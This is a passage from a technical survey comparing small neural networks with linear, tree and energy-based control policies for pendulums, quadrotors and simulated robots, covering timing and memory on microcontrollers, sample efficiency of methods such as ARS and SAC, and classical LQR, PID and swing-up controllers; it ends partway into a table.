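Evolution without the linear controller failed only on the quadrotor, with the 2×2 and 4×4 networks at 50 Hz and the 2×2 network at 100 Hz. The deep reinforcement learning policies did badly even though their test was easier, checking only the safety limits and only in the initial region. Since evolution found safe policies among networks of the same sizes, most of those failures must come from the training rather than the size of the networks.

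However, evolution had access to more computing power than deep reinforcement learning. It took one to four hours for Cartpole and sometimes more than ten for the quadrotor, on a cluster where it could use up to 1,000 processor cores. Each deep reinforcement learning run took about three hours on one core. A ten-hour evolution run that kept all 1,000 cores busy would use 10,000 core-hours, compared with about three for a deep reinforcement learning run. A team that can run a slightly larger network may prefer to avoid the extra computation.

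#### Time, memory and energy on the chip

The researchers then ran forty networks on the microcontroller, with five sizes for each combination of task, control rate and form of evolution-trained policy. One action took between 10 and 259 µs, at most 2.6% of the 10 ms available at 100 Hz. The networks occupied 0.5 to 7.5 kB of flash storage and at most 304 bytes of working memory. The jitter was below 25 nanoseconds, because such a network performs the same operations whatever its inputs. A tree branches according to its inputs, so its timing can vary a little more, but its depth limits the number of comparisons.

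Computing each action used 0.25 to 3.67 microjoules. At 100 Hz, the largest quadrotor network raised the chip's power from 0.68 milliwatts when idle to 1.04 milliwatts. Replacing it with a linear policy or a tree would therefore save at most 0.36 milliwatts, which is negligible compared with the power needed to turn four rotors.

#### Tests on real machines

The physical tests used the best-scoring verified policy from each method, so they did not cover every size. In the Cartpole test, the cart started 0.28 metres from its target. The policy trained by evolution alone brought it to the target with little error at control rates of both 50 Hz and 100 Hz. The residual version oscillated slightly at 50 Hz and persistently at 100 Hz. The residual deep reinforcement learning policies oscillated at both rates, and the only plain deep reinforcement learning policy that had passed verification was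 severely unstable.

The quadrotor flew between a series of points in an indoor cage measuring 4 by 4 by 2.5 metres. The policy trained by evolution alone completed the course. The residual version crashed at both control rates, even though every size of it had passed the check in simulation. Cao and colleagues blame its fixed linear controller, which they designed from an approximate model of the drone. In a simulator with the manufacturer's more accurate model, the residual policy did better than the plain one. The statistical guarantee holds only for the simulated conditions from which the test cases were drawn.

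In these tests, Cartpole ran on a Raspberry Pi and the quadrotor on a 180 MHz flight controller, rather than on the chip used for the timing measurements. Both processors are fast enough that this hardly weakens the result. A more serious limitation for this section is that none of the four methods was a linear policy or a tree on its own, so the study does not show whether a readable policy would have passed the same check.

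A small MLP can meet the usual deadlines in low-dimensional control with at least 97% of the control period to spare. The need for speed alone is therefore not a reason to choose a policy that people can read, though it is a reason to avoid very large networks on small chips.

### Faster loops and cheaper chips

The case for very simple policies is stronger in electric motors, where the innermost control loop can run tens of thousands of times per second. *Enhancing Field-Oriented Control of Electric Drives with Tiny Neural Network* (Mouk Elele, Zhuang and Pau, 2025) studies a loop at 30 kHz, which leaves 33.3 µs per action. The usual controller for this loop is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which is in effect a linear policy with two constants, one multiplying the current error and the other the accumulated error.

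In simulation, a network with 1,400 parameters, trained to correct the PI controller's output, cut the largest overshoot in motor speed from 0.24 to 0.03 in one test and from 0.25 to 0.08 in another. But the network took 207 µs to run on a 170 MHz microcontroller, six times the control period. Removing three-quarters of the parameters, leaving 340, reduced the time by only 38%, to 128 µs. The PI controller alone is clearly faster, but it controls the motor less well.

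Some networks are fast enough even for control at 30 kHz, which allows about 33 µs per step. Cao and colleagues' 4×4 Cartpole network took 19.7 µs on a slower chip, though this doesn't establish whether a network that small could improve on a PI controller.

Simple policies also have an advantage on older and cheaper chips, especially those without hardware for decimal arithmetic. In *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019), a network took up to 33 ms on an 89 MHz chip. That was acceptable for its slow application but would be too slow for control at 50 Hz. At the extreme, Alavilli and colleagues list an insect-sized flying robot whose 8-bit chip runs at 4 to 8 MHz, with 128 bytes of working memory and 2 kB of flash storage. The 32×32 quadrotor network would not fit on it. The 8×8 network needs 1.5 kB of flash and 96 bytes of working memory,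 so it would barely fit, and it would run very slowly. A linear policy would need about 0.2 kB for its constants.

### Few parameters do not guarantee speed

Model predictive control (MPC) shows that a readable policy can be slow to run. Brandner, Gros and Lucia (2025), in *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control*, treat MPC as a policy with a few adjustable parameters and call it highly interpretable, because it outputs both its planned actions and the states it predicts will result. But it must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can take far longer than evaluating a network with thousands of weights.

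De Baecke and colleagues replaced their MPC controller with a network trained to imitate it. The network has three hidden layers of 512 neurons and needs about 530,000 multiply-adds. On a laptop processor it took 4.8 ms on average and 10.6 ms at worst, about 70 times faster than MPC's worst case. On the laptop's graphics chip, the worst case was just under 1 ms. In simulation from 1,000 starting states, both controllers succeeded in 91.5% of cases, only the network in 4.2%, and only MPC in 4.3%. The network took a median of 1.62 seconds to reach the target, compared with 1.35 for MPC. It also swung up and balanced the real pendulum, running at 250 Hz.

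Faster solvers have narrowed this gap. Alavilli and colleagues ran MPC at 500 Hz on the Crazyflie's own 168 MHz chip by using a simplified linear model and doing much of the calculation in advance. At 1,000 Hz, the same solver can complete only one or two iterations per action, too few to respect limits such as obstacles reliably. Grillo and Plancher's *AccelMPC* (2026) reached 1,000 Hz and avoided moving obstacles by adding a six-gram circuit board with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with circuits configurable for a specific task. In *WarpMPC* (2026), a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons imitates MPC and controls a Crazyflie's thrusts without an extra board.

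A controller can also avoid the repeated search by storing the answers. For linear models, the exact MPC policy consists of many linear rules, each valid in its own region, and a binary search tree can quickly find the right one. However, the number of regions grows with how far ahead the controller plans, so the tree may be too large to build or read. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) reports that building such trees was already intractable at three steps for both of its examples, one of which was a pendulum on a cart. Networks that approximated the same policies took 1.6 and 3.8 ms on a very cheap microcontroller.

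### Pruning, quantisation and logic circuits

Engineers who need a faster policy can also shrink a network. Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little. Quantisation stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, which saves memory and allows simpler arithmetic.

Kresse and Lampert cite several studies that removed more than 95% of a policy network's weights without reducing its return. Removing weights does not always make a network faster, because ordinary hardware handles scattered missing weights poorly. When Mouk Elele and colleagues removed whole neurons from their motor network, its running time rose from 207 to 232 µs. When they also quantised it to 8 bits, the running time rose to 372 µs. The weights shrank from 5.7 to 1.4 KiB, but the supporting code grew from 15 to 32 KiB.

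Quantisation works better when the training method accounts for it and the hardware suits it. Kresse and Lampert trained policies with 2- or 3-bit weights for five simulated robots and designed circuits to run them on a small FPGA. The policies' returns were within one standard deviation of those of full-precision networks, and each action took 0.2 to 243 µs to compute. In an earlier study they cite, a network for a real inverted pendulum was quantised only after training, and it kept most of its return at 4 bits but not at 3.

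Compressing a policy after training has another disadvantage. Cao and colleagues point out that compression changes the policy, so any guarantee about the original no longer applies. An engineer can repeat the check on the compressed policy, but the policy may fail it.

The fastest policies here have no weights. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025), Kresse and Lampert convert each observation into yes-or-no answers by comparing it with 63 thresholds. Two layers of small lookup tables then combine the answers, six at a time. On the same FPGA, these logic circuits produce an action in 10 to 30 nanoseconds, using about one to two nanojoules. Those times exclude reading sensors and driving motors, which usually limit a robot's control rate. Such speed matters more in particle physics. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes systems there that must decide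 within microseconds which collisions to record.

The circuits lost little return on most tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, their median return was 3,100, compared with 2,800 for a full-precision network. On the two-legged Walker2d, both had a median of 5,000. On HalfCheetah, where the robot has to run as fast as it can, the circuits reached 7,500 and the network 11,500. A much larger circuit, with 16,384 tables per layer, reached 10,300.

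A small decision tree should also run in a few clock cycles on an FPGA, because the chip can make all of the tree's comparisons at once. Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for trained tree or formula policies on FPGAs or microcontrollers. The logic circuits are the closest case, since their first step resembles a tree's threshold tests, but they are only partly readable. An engineer can see which observations the circuit uses. On Humanoid, a simulated person with 376 observations, about 100 are unconnected. But to find out what the circuit does with the rest, the engineer would have to follow more than 2,000 tables with 64 entries each.

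## Do policies with fewer parameters learn from less data?

Failures in simulation do no damage, but a real pendulum wears out its bearings, and a quadrotor that explores badly breaks its rotors. Engineers who train a controller on hardware therefore care about sample efficiency, which is how little interaction with the environment a method needs to reach a given return. Whether a smaller policy needs less data depends on the training method. For one family of methods, there is mathematical support for the intuition that a policy with 4 parameters needs less data than one with 4,481 because there is less to learn. The intuition is less reliable for the methods most people use now, and in some recent experiments the larger networks needed less data.

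### Random search in 4 dimensions or 4,481

The simplest way to train a policy is to change its numbers at random and see whether the return improves. Suppose the policy has d parameters, collected in a vector θ. Random search draws a vector δ of the same length, with each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then runs two episodes, one with the parameters θ + νδ and one with θ − νδ, where ν is a small number. The difference between the two returns shows how steeply the return rises along δ, so the method moves the parameters in proportion to

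ĝ = δ · [J(θ + νδ) − J(θ − νδ)] / 2ν.

When ν is small, the average of ĝ is very close to the gradient g, the direction in which the return rises fastest. A single estimate can still be far from g.

The linear pendulum policy has parameters w₁, w₂, w₃ and b. If only w₃, the weight on angular velocity, still needs to change, and the return rises by 1 for each unit of w₃, then the true gradient is (0, 0, 1, 0). If the draw is δ = (0.5, −1.2, 0.8, 0.3), the slope along δ is 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8δ = (0.40, −0.96, 0.64, 0.24). A step in this direction improves w₃, but it moves w₂, which was already right, by even more.

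Over many draws these errors cancel. The variance of the estimate is 2 for w₃ and 1 for each of the other parameters, which makes 5 in total. In general, if the returns themselves contain no noise, the total variance is

(d + 1) ‖g‖²,

and averaging over N pairs of episodes divides it by N. To bring the variance down to the squared length of the gradient, the search needs d + 1 pairs. That means 10 episodes for the linear pendulum policy and 8,964 for an MLP with two hidden layers of 64. If an episode takes ten seconds, one step of training costs less than two minutes in the first case and about 25 hours in the second. Random starting positions add further noise, which also grows in proportion to d.

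This calculation overestimates how much data networks need. Many changes to a network's weights barely affect its actions, so errors in those directions do little harm. The amount of data needed depends on how many directions affect the return, and the parameter count is only an upper limit on that number.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO put the randomness somewhere else. They keep the parameters fixed during an episode and add noise to the actions. If the policy's average action in state s is μ(s) and the noise has variance σ², each step contributes

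A · (a − μ(s)) / σ² · ∇μ(s)

to the estimate. Here a is the action taken, A measures how much better things went afterwards than expected, and ∇μ(s) is the rate at which the average action changes with each parameter. If a random extra push to the left turned out well, the method makes pushes to the left more likely in similar states.

The computer can calculate ∇μ(s) exactly for any number of parameters, because it has the policy's formula. It has to learn only the effects of the actions from experience, and a pendulum episode contains 200 actions whether the policy has 4 parameters or 4,481. More parameters can still slow learning, but less directly, for instance by letting the policy fit chance patterns in the data. However, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that the noise grows with the length of the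 episode. Random search over the parameters should therefore do best when the policy is small and the episodes are long.

### Augmented random search

In 2018 many researchers believed that random search needed far more data than policy gradients. Mania and colleagues tested this on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots have to move forward. They used only linear policies. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 observations and six motors, the policy is a matrix M of 102 weights, and for Hopper, with 11 observations and three motors, it has 33. Their method, augmented random search (ARS), starts with all weights at zero and repeats these steps:

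1. Draw N random matrices δ of the same shape as M.
2. For each δ, run one episode with the weights M + νδ and one with M − νδ. In both, rescale every observation by subtracting its average over all states seen so far and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Rank the directions by the better of their two returns and keep the best b.
4. Calculate σ_R, the standard deviation of the 2b returns that remain.
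5. For each remaining direction, multiply δ by the return of the "plus" episode minus that of the "minus" episode. Add these up, multiply the sum by α / (b σ_R), where α is a step size, and add the result to M.

Suppose there are two directions and b is 1. Moving each way along the first gives returns of 300 and 100, and the second gives 40 and 20. ARS drops the second because both of its returns are poor. The standard deviation of 300 and 100 is 100, so the weights move by α × 200/100 = 2α times the first δ. If every return were ten times larger, the step would be the same.

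This scaling matters because the spread of returns changes during training. Once the simulated Humanoid can walk, a small change to its policy's weights may make it fall early, so the returns vary enormously. Mania and colleagues found that without the scaling, steps at iteration 300 would be a thousand times larger than at the start. Rescaling the observations helps the search explore their weights more evenly. Without it, if one observation ranges from 90 to 100 and another from −1 to 1, the same change in weight has a far larger effect through the first.

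In four of the tasks, the reward includes a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen. ARS tended to find policies that collected this bonus by keeping the robot still, so the bonus was subtracted during training and restored for evaluation.

#### Episodes needed to reach a threshold

The table shows how many episodes each method needed, averaged over three runs. The natural gradient is a policy-gradient method that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour. TRPO, a related method, limits this change, and here it trained a neural network. The figures for both methods come from an earlier paper by another group.

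| Task | Return to reach | ARS, linear | Natural gradient, linear | Natural gradient, radial-basis | TRPO, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 427 | 1,450 | 1,550 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
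| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | about 130,000 | unknown |

ARS needed the fewest episodes on four of the six tasks. On Walker2d it needed 68% more episodes than TRPO, and on Humanoid it needed slightly more than the natural gradient.

The policies' small size does not fully explain these results. The natural gradient also trained linear policies, but it needed seven times as many episodes as ARS on Hopper. On four tasks it learned faster with radial-basis policies, which normally have more weights than linear ones. The effect of the training method is clearest between two versions of ARS whose policies had the same number of weights. Without rescaled observations and the selection of directions, ARS needed 89,493 episodes on Hopper instead of 1,973, and 392,000 on Walker2d instead of 24,000.

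Comparing ARS with evolution strategies comes closer to testing the theory. Evolution strategies are the random-search methods that Cao and colleagues later used for their micro networks, and the version that Mania and colleagues compared with ARS trains neural networks. ARS reached the same thresholds with about 23 times fewer simulator steps on Swimmer, 16 times fewer on Hopper, and five times fewer on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

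The linear policy needed less data, as the theory predicts, but the two methods differ in more than policy size. For example, evolution strategies replace returns with their ranks and use a different rule for choosing step sizes. The saving is also smaller than the simple formula predicts. An MLP with two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,702 parameters on HalfCheetah, 56 times as many as the linear policy, so a network of that size should have needed much more than five times the data.

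Small policies did save computing time. On Humanoid, ARS took a median of 21 minutes on 48 processors, or about 17 hours of total processor time. Evolution strategies took 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 hours in total.

#### Losses, and a test with 100 random seeds

Thresholds can hide large differences in what methods achieve with more data. After one million steps on Walker2d, ARS reached a return of 894 and PPO about 3,500. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, ARS reached 5,024 and soft actor-critic (SAC) about 11,500. The table below adds TD7, an actor-critic method from 2023. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses TD7's returns after five million steps as a reference for near-final performance.

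| Task | Steps for ARS and SAC | ARS | SAC, 2018 | TD7, 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 | 4,075 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 | 18,165 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 | 7,397 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 | 10,133 |

The TD7 results come from newer versions of the tasks, so small differences mean little. But on HalfCheetah and Ant, TD7 earned more than three times the return of ARS with half the data. ARS matched the best methods of 2018 on several tasks, but it is no longer among the most sample-efficient methods. With other settings and no fixed limit on data, its linear policies reached returns of 6,722 on HalfCheetah and 11,389 on Walker2d. Its low Walker2d score at one million steps therefore reflects slow learning rather than a limit of linear policies.

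Mania and colleagues then repeated the training with 100 different random seeds, which determine the random numbers a run uses. About 70% of runs succeeded on each task except Walker2d, where only 20% did. Some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more training, while others settled into odd but stable gaits. Some Humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

At a 20% success rate on Walker2d, an engineer would need five training runs on average to get one good policy. If failed runs last as long as successful ones, that raises the 24,000 episodes in the first table to about 120,000. The competing methods may fail just as often, but their results come from only three to six runs each, which is too few to tell.

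The published numbers also leave out the data used for tuning. Mania and colleagues, like other groups, tried many settings for each task and reported the best. They ask whether a fair measurement should count those episodes too, and for someone training on a real machine it clearly should. ARS has an advantage here because it has only three or four settings to tune, and its success rate varied about as much between settings as between random seeds.

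### Low-rank policies

Rozada, Wai and Marques (2025), in *Multilinear Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Policy-Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a compact policy class that is more flexible than a linear map. Imagine dividing each of the pendulum's three observations into 100 intervals and storing one torque for every combination. The table would have a million entries, far too many to learn one by one. A low-rank policy instead builds each entry as a sum of K products:

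torque(i, j, k) = a₁(i) b₁(j) c₁(k) + … + a_K(i) b_K(j) c_K(k).

Each of the K products multiplies three numbers, one for the interval that the cosine falls in, one for the sine's interval and one for the velocity's. The policy stores only these numbers. With 100 intervals per variable, that makes K × (100 + 100 + 100) numbers, or 1,500 for K = 5. Learning in one state also changes the policy's action in every other state that shares an interval with that state, so the policy can generalise from little experience.

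Rozada and colleagues tested whether so few products are enough by training a neural network on the pendulum with PPO and copying its actions into a table of this kind. Five products reproduced the table's million entries with negligible error, so the network had learned a much simpler rule than its size allowed. A person could plot the fifteen curves that make up such a policy, but its 1,500 numbers are far more than the few dozen in a readable policy.

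Low-rank policies trained directly on the pendulum and Mountain Car had fewer parameters than neural networks in every case and nearly always reached high returns in fewer episodes. The experiments covered continuous and discrete actions and three policy-gradient methods, with 100 runs of every combination. They compared the median returns of low-rank policies, networks and radial-basis policies. A network trained with TRPO learned faster on the pendulum with discrete actions, and networks ended with slightly higher returns in two of the pendulum comparisons.

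These results favor low-rank policies, but they don't show that policies with fewer parameters learn from less data. The form of the policy seems to matter more than its size. The radial-basis policies had the fewest parameters, but in most cases they learned more slowly than the low-rank policies and ended with lower returns. On a larger problem, in which a radio transmitter has to divide its power between two channels, the low-rank policy learned much faster than the network despite having only modestly fewer parameters.

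The comparison may also have disadvantaged the networks. Rozada and colleagues searched for the smallest networks that could still earn high returns, which are not necessarily the fastest to train. The low-rank agents also had low-rank critics, so some of the gain may come from the critic rather than the policy.

### Learning the dynamics first

Some methods need very little data because they learn how the machine behaves before they look for a policy. Mania and colleagues included a test that isolates this effect. The task is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and action plus noise:

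x′ = A x + B u + noise.

The controller has to keep the state x near zero without using large actions u. In this example, x and u each have three components, and x slowly grows without limit if the controller does nothing. The best policy is known to be linear, with nine weights.

ARS found nearly optimal weights, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a method that estimated A and B from data and then calculated the best policy for those estimates. Both methods produced the same kind of policy, with nine weights, so the size of the policy doesn't explain the difference in data.

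The saving comes from learning more from each episode. Each recorded step gives three equations for the 18 unknown entries of A and B, so six suitable steps would be enough to find them all if there were no noise. ARS reduces each episode, however long, to one number, the return.

PILCO and SINDy-RL, two methods known for learning control from little data, also fit a model first. PILCO fits a statistical model to the recorded transitions and improves its policy, often a radial-basis one, against the model's predictions. SINDy-RL fits short equations to the dynamics and trains a neural network on them. It then fits a small formula to the network's actions, so the saving in data comes before the small policy exists. Having few state variables makes the dynamics easier to learn, but this helps a network policy as much as a linear one.

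### Larger networks that need less data

Researchers in continuous control used to keep their networks small because larger ones often trained badly, but work since 2024 has changed this. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 15,000 agents to find out what lets a larger network learn. The resulting method, BRO, builds on SAC, which stores past experience and reuses it to train its critic. BRO's critic has about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size.

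With one million steps of experience on each of 40 simulated tasks, BRO, which uses a large critic, outperformed every method in the comparison. On the hardest tasks, with a dog and a humanoid, a leading method that learns a model of the dynamics needed about 2.5 times as many steps to reach the same returns. A large critic can therefore sometimes save more data than a learned model. The gains from enlarging the critic levelled off at about five million parameters.

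BRO's results depended on its network design as well as its size. On the dog tasks, it reached an average return of 764 with its own design and 167 with a plain MLP. The plain network's estimates of future return grew out of control. BRO avoids this by rescaling the signals inside the network after each layer, penalising large weights, and periodically restarting the network from scratch while keeping the stored experience.

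Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *SimBa* when they enlarged SAC's networks from 0.1 to 17 million parameters on three humanoid tasks. Returns fell as plain MLPs grew but rose as their own design grew. That design gives the observations a direct linear path through the network, so the network starts out computing a fairly simple function and adds complexity only where training requires it. Designs that started simpler also earned higher returns. A network with millions of parameters can therefore behave like a simple policy, which is another reason parameter count predicts data needs so poorly. A successor, *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keeps the weights and internal signals at a fixed length so that even larger networks train stably.

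Kim and colleagues applied the idea to simulators that run 1,024 copies of a robot at once. Their networks have 2.5 million parameters, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 million in standard methods of this kind. The method updates its networks only twice for every 1,024 new steps. It outperformed PPO by a wide margin on robots with many joints and did about as well as PPO on simpler ones.

Lee and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of their design grew with the number of observations. Most of the evidence for large networks thus comes from problems with dozens or hundreds of inputs. For a pendulum or a cart, a larger network probably saves little data, and these studies give no reason to replace a small policy that already works.

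### A small actor beside a large critic

In the actor-critic methods above, most of the benefit of larger networks comes from enlarging the critic, which the engineer discards after training, so these results are weak evidence against small policies. Nauman and colleagues found that enlarging the actor helped much less and sometimes did harm. Lee and colleagues found that returns rose as the critic grew but tended to fall as the actor grew. By default, their actor has layers of width 128 and their critic has layers of width 512.

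A toy problem in *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues, 2021) shows why the critic may need more capacity than the actor. An agent on a line observes its distance o to a target, moves by a, and receives a reward of −|o − a|. The best policy is a = o, which takes a single weight of 1. But the critic has to represent −|o − a|, which peaks where a equals o and falls on both sides, so no weighted sum of o and a can match it.

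When Mysore and colleagues gave both the actor and the critic a single neuron, the agent did not learn. When the critic had two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, the one-neuron actor learned consistently. Someone who tested only actors and critics of equal size would have concluded that the policy needed dozens of neurons.

They then looked for the smallest adequate networks on standard tasks. For each task and training method, they shrank the actor and critic together until returns fell below a threshold, with a 10% tolerance. They then kept the critic at that size and shrank the actor further. On average, this second step removed 77% of the actor's parameters.

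On the pendulum, three of the four training methods worked with an actor with two hidden layers of four neurons and a critic with two layers of 16. The fourth, PPO, needed two layers of 128 for both networks. The small actor has 41 parameters, about as many as a depth-3 tree with linear leaves. Trained with SAC, it averaged a return of −154, compared with −140 for an actor with two layers of 256. On HalfCheetah, a SAC actor with two layers of 32 averaged 9,619, compared with 11,555 for the full-sized one, so shrinking the actor can lower the return. Mysore and colleagues did not measure whether the small actors needed more or less data to reach these returns.

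In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) found that small actors can make the data worse. They trained SAC on a set of simulated robots, keeping the critic at its usual two layers of 256 neurons. They reduced the actor's layers from 256 neurons to 128, 32 and 8, which left 32%, 5% and 1% of its weights. Returns fell on every task as the actor shrank.

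To find out why shrinking the actor hurt performance, researchers swapped training data between small and full-sized actors. A full-sized actor did worse when it learned from a small actor's experience, and the smaller the actor that collected the data, the worse it did. On the tasks where shrinking had hurt most, the smallest actor generally improved when it learned from the full-sized actor's experience. Much of the loss therefore came from training, because the small actor tried too narrow a range of actions to find the better policies it could represent.

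The critic contributed to the small actors' loss of return. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate future return. With a small actor, this rule overcorrected, and the critics undervalued actions worth trying. Mastikhina and colleagues instead used the average or the higher of the two estimates. This recovered much of the lost return, and on a version of Hopper some small actors did better than the full-sized actor with the standard rule. Several common ways of regularising the critic did not help much. Nauman and colleagues also stopped using the lower estimate in BRO, and this was one of the changes that mattered most.

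The same remedy helped when Mastikhina and colleagues hid two-thirds of the observations from the actor. This matters for readable policies, which often use only a few observations to keep their rules short.

Both studies shrank neural networks and did not test trees or formulas. A linear or radial-basis actor could replace the network without changing the method, which uses the critic's estimates to adjust each weight according to how that weight changes the action. An ordinary decision tree is harder to train this way. Moving one of its thresholds slightly leaves the action unchanged in almost every state and makes it jump in a few, so the critic's estimates give almost no indication of which way to move the threshold.

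## How much return do linear and radial-basis policies give up?

Linear policies give up no return at all on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the problem from the previous section in which state x and action u lead to the next state x′ = A x + B u + noise. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the engineer chooses the matrices Q and R to set the penalties for straying from the target and for using large actions. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, gives the solution. If the task goes on indefinitely, the best policy of any kind is u = −Kx, where

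K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹ BᵀMA

and M solves the Riccati equation

M = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹ BᵀMA.

Apart from a constant due to the noise, xᵀMx is the lowest possible future cost from state x.

An example with one state variable shows why the best policy is linear. Suppose the state x doubles at every step unless the controller applies an action u, so that x′ = 2x + u, and each step costs x² + u². If the lowest future cost from x′ is Mx′², the best u minimises u² + M(2x + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −2Mx/(1 + M), which is proportional to x whatever M is. The resulting cost is again a multiple of x², so the same argument applies at every earlier step. The multiple settles at M = 4.24, which gives u = −1.62x, and the state then shrinks to 38% of its size at each step. Noise raises the cost but doesn't change the best policy.

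No real machine is exactly linear, but Recht points out that many are close to linear over the range in which they normally operate, and that engineers work hard to design them that way. Cart Pole is a good example. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, and up to that angle sin θ differs from θ by less than 1%. If we treat the equations of motion as linear and give each squared state variable and the squared force a weight of 1, the continuous-time version of the formula gives a controller with four numbers:

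force = 1.0x + 2.3ẋ + 31.9θ + 8.2θ̇.

Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's lean in radians, the dots mark velocities, and everything is positive to the right. The standard task only allows a fixed push left or right, so this controller needs a version with adjustable force. The weights on θ and θ̇ move the cart under the falling pole. The weight on x brings the cart back towards the centre indirectly. When the cart is too far right, this weight pushes it further right, which tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to follow the pole back.

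### PID controllers

Factories commonly use another linear policy, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It observes only the error e, the difference between the target and the measured value:

u = k_p e + k_i ∫e dt + k_d de/dt.

The integral term gives the controller a simple memory. If a steady load keeps a motor slightly too slow, the accumulated error grows until the controller compensates. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) tuned the three gains with a random search based on ARS. In one simulation, the search started from gains near zero and found the target values of 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0. In another, the strength of the process's response drifted by 30% over 400 episodes, and the search adjusted the gains to keep the error steady.

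These simulations can't show how much a PID controller gives up, because the target behaviour came from a PID controller. The electric motor example described earlier suggests the loss can be large, since adding a network to the motor's PI controller removed most of the speed overshoot in simulation.

### Swinging up a pendulum

A balancing controller only has to work near one state. Swinging up the pendulum introduced at the start takes the rod through very different states, and there a linear policy fails completely. The rod's energy in joules, measured from upright and at rest, is

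E = ω²/6 + 5 cos θ − 5,

which is −10 when the rod hangs still. Torque changes this energy at a rate of torque × ω, so pushing with the velocity adds energy and pushing against it removes energy.

A linear policy that can balance the rod also brakes it at the bottom, so it never builds up enough energy to reach the top. A typical balancing policy ends up holding the rod about 24 degrees from the bottom, where gravity cancels the maximum torque. A stronger motor could lift the rod directly with the same linear policy. *Design energy shaping swing-up controller*, a tutorial for the mechanics simulation library trep, uses an energy-based controller because the torque is limited there too.

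Control engineers solve the problem by regulating the energy first and balancing afterwards. In a lecture at MIT, Tedrake explains the method for a torque-driven pendulum: push in the direction of the velocity to add energy, then switch to an LQR policy near the top. For our pendulum, one such policy is

torque = −10θ − 2ω if θ is within 0.3 radians of upright,

torque = −kEω otherwise, with k = 1,

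where the simulator cuts off torques beyond ±2. While E is negative, the second rule pushes with the motion. If E becomes positive, the same rule brakes. At full torque, the rod swings about 49 degrees to one side, about 122 degrees to the other, and reaches the top on the third swing. A rod that hangs perfectly still needs a nudge to get started, because ω is zero.

This policy has four constants to tune (10, 2, 0.3 and k), as many as the linear policy that fails. The formula for E adds two more, but these are properties of the rod that an engineer can measure. The linear policy therefore fails because of its form, and changing that form is an alternative to adding parameters. The pendulum formula of Cyranka and colleagues uses a similar idea.

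In many laboratory versions, the motor moves the pivot sideways instead of turning the rod. Åström and Furuta (1996), in *Swinging Up a Pendulum by Energy Control*, derived a rule for this case with one constant, k, besides the acceleration limit:

acceleration = sat(k(E − E₀)) · sign(ω cos θ).

E₀ is the desired energy, and "sat" caps the value at the greatest acceleration the motor can produce. The cosine appears because moving the pivot has opposite effects on the rod's energy above and below the horizontal. The rod reaches the top in one swing after a single burst if the maximum acceleration is twice gravity, but it needs ten swings if the maximum is about 0.13 times gravity.

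The energy rule is slower than the fastest possible strategy, which adds more energy than the rod needs and removes the excess before the rod reaches the top. With a maximum acceleration of five times gravity, the excess is more than 200%, which makes the fastest strategy very sensitive to errors in the model. With weak motors, the two strategies start identically and differ only at the end. Åström and Furuta recommend the energy rule with a 10–20% excess, followed by a separate controller that catches the rod.

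Engineers have extended this approach with few extra constants. *Solving the cart-pole swing-up problem with energy shaping and LQR for stabilization* adds two constants that keep the cart near the centre, for a total of three in the swing-up. For a rotary pendulum, *Enhancement of Energy-Based Swing-Up Controller via Entropy Search* (2019) uses four gains and switches to an LQR policy within 20 degrees of upright. Åström, Aracil and Gordillo (2005), in *A new family of smooth strategies for swinging up a pendulum*, avoided the switch with one smooth formula that swings the rod up and balances it from almost every starting state. *Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) proves that a swing-up rule for the cart-pole brings the pendulum to the right energy from every starting state except hanging at rest.

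A radial-basis policy can also solve the swing-up without any knowledge of energy, but it needs more parameters to do so.

### Linear policies on walking robots

Nobody has derived an equally short rule for the simulated robots in the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, so researchers have to train linear policies and test them. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained linear and radial-basis policies with the natural gradient. The table compares these policies' returns with those of two kinds of network. The TRPO scores are from OpenAI's website as of February 2017, and the last column repeats TD7's scores from the previous section.

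| Task | Linear | Radial-basis | Network, TRPO | Network, TD7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
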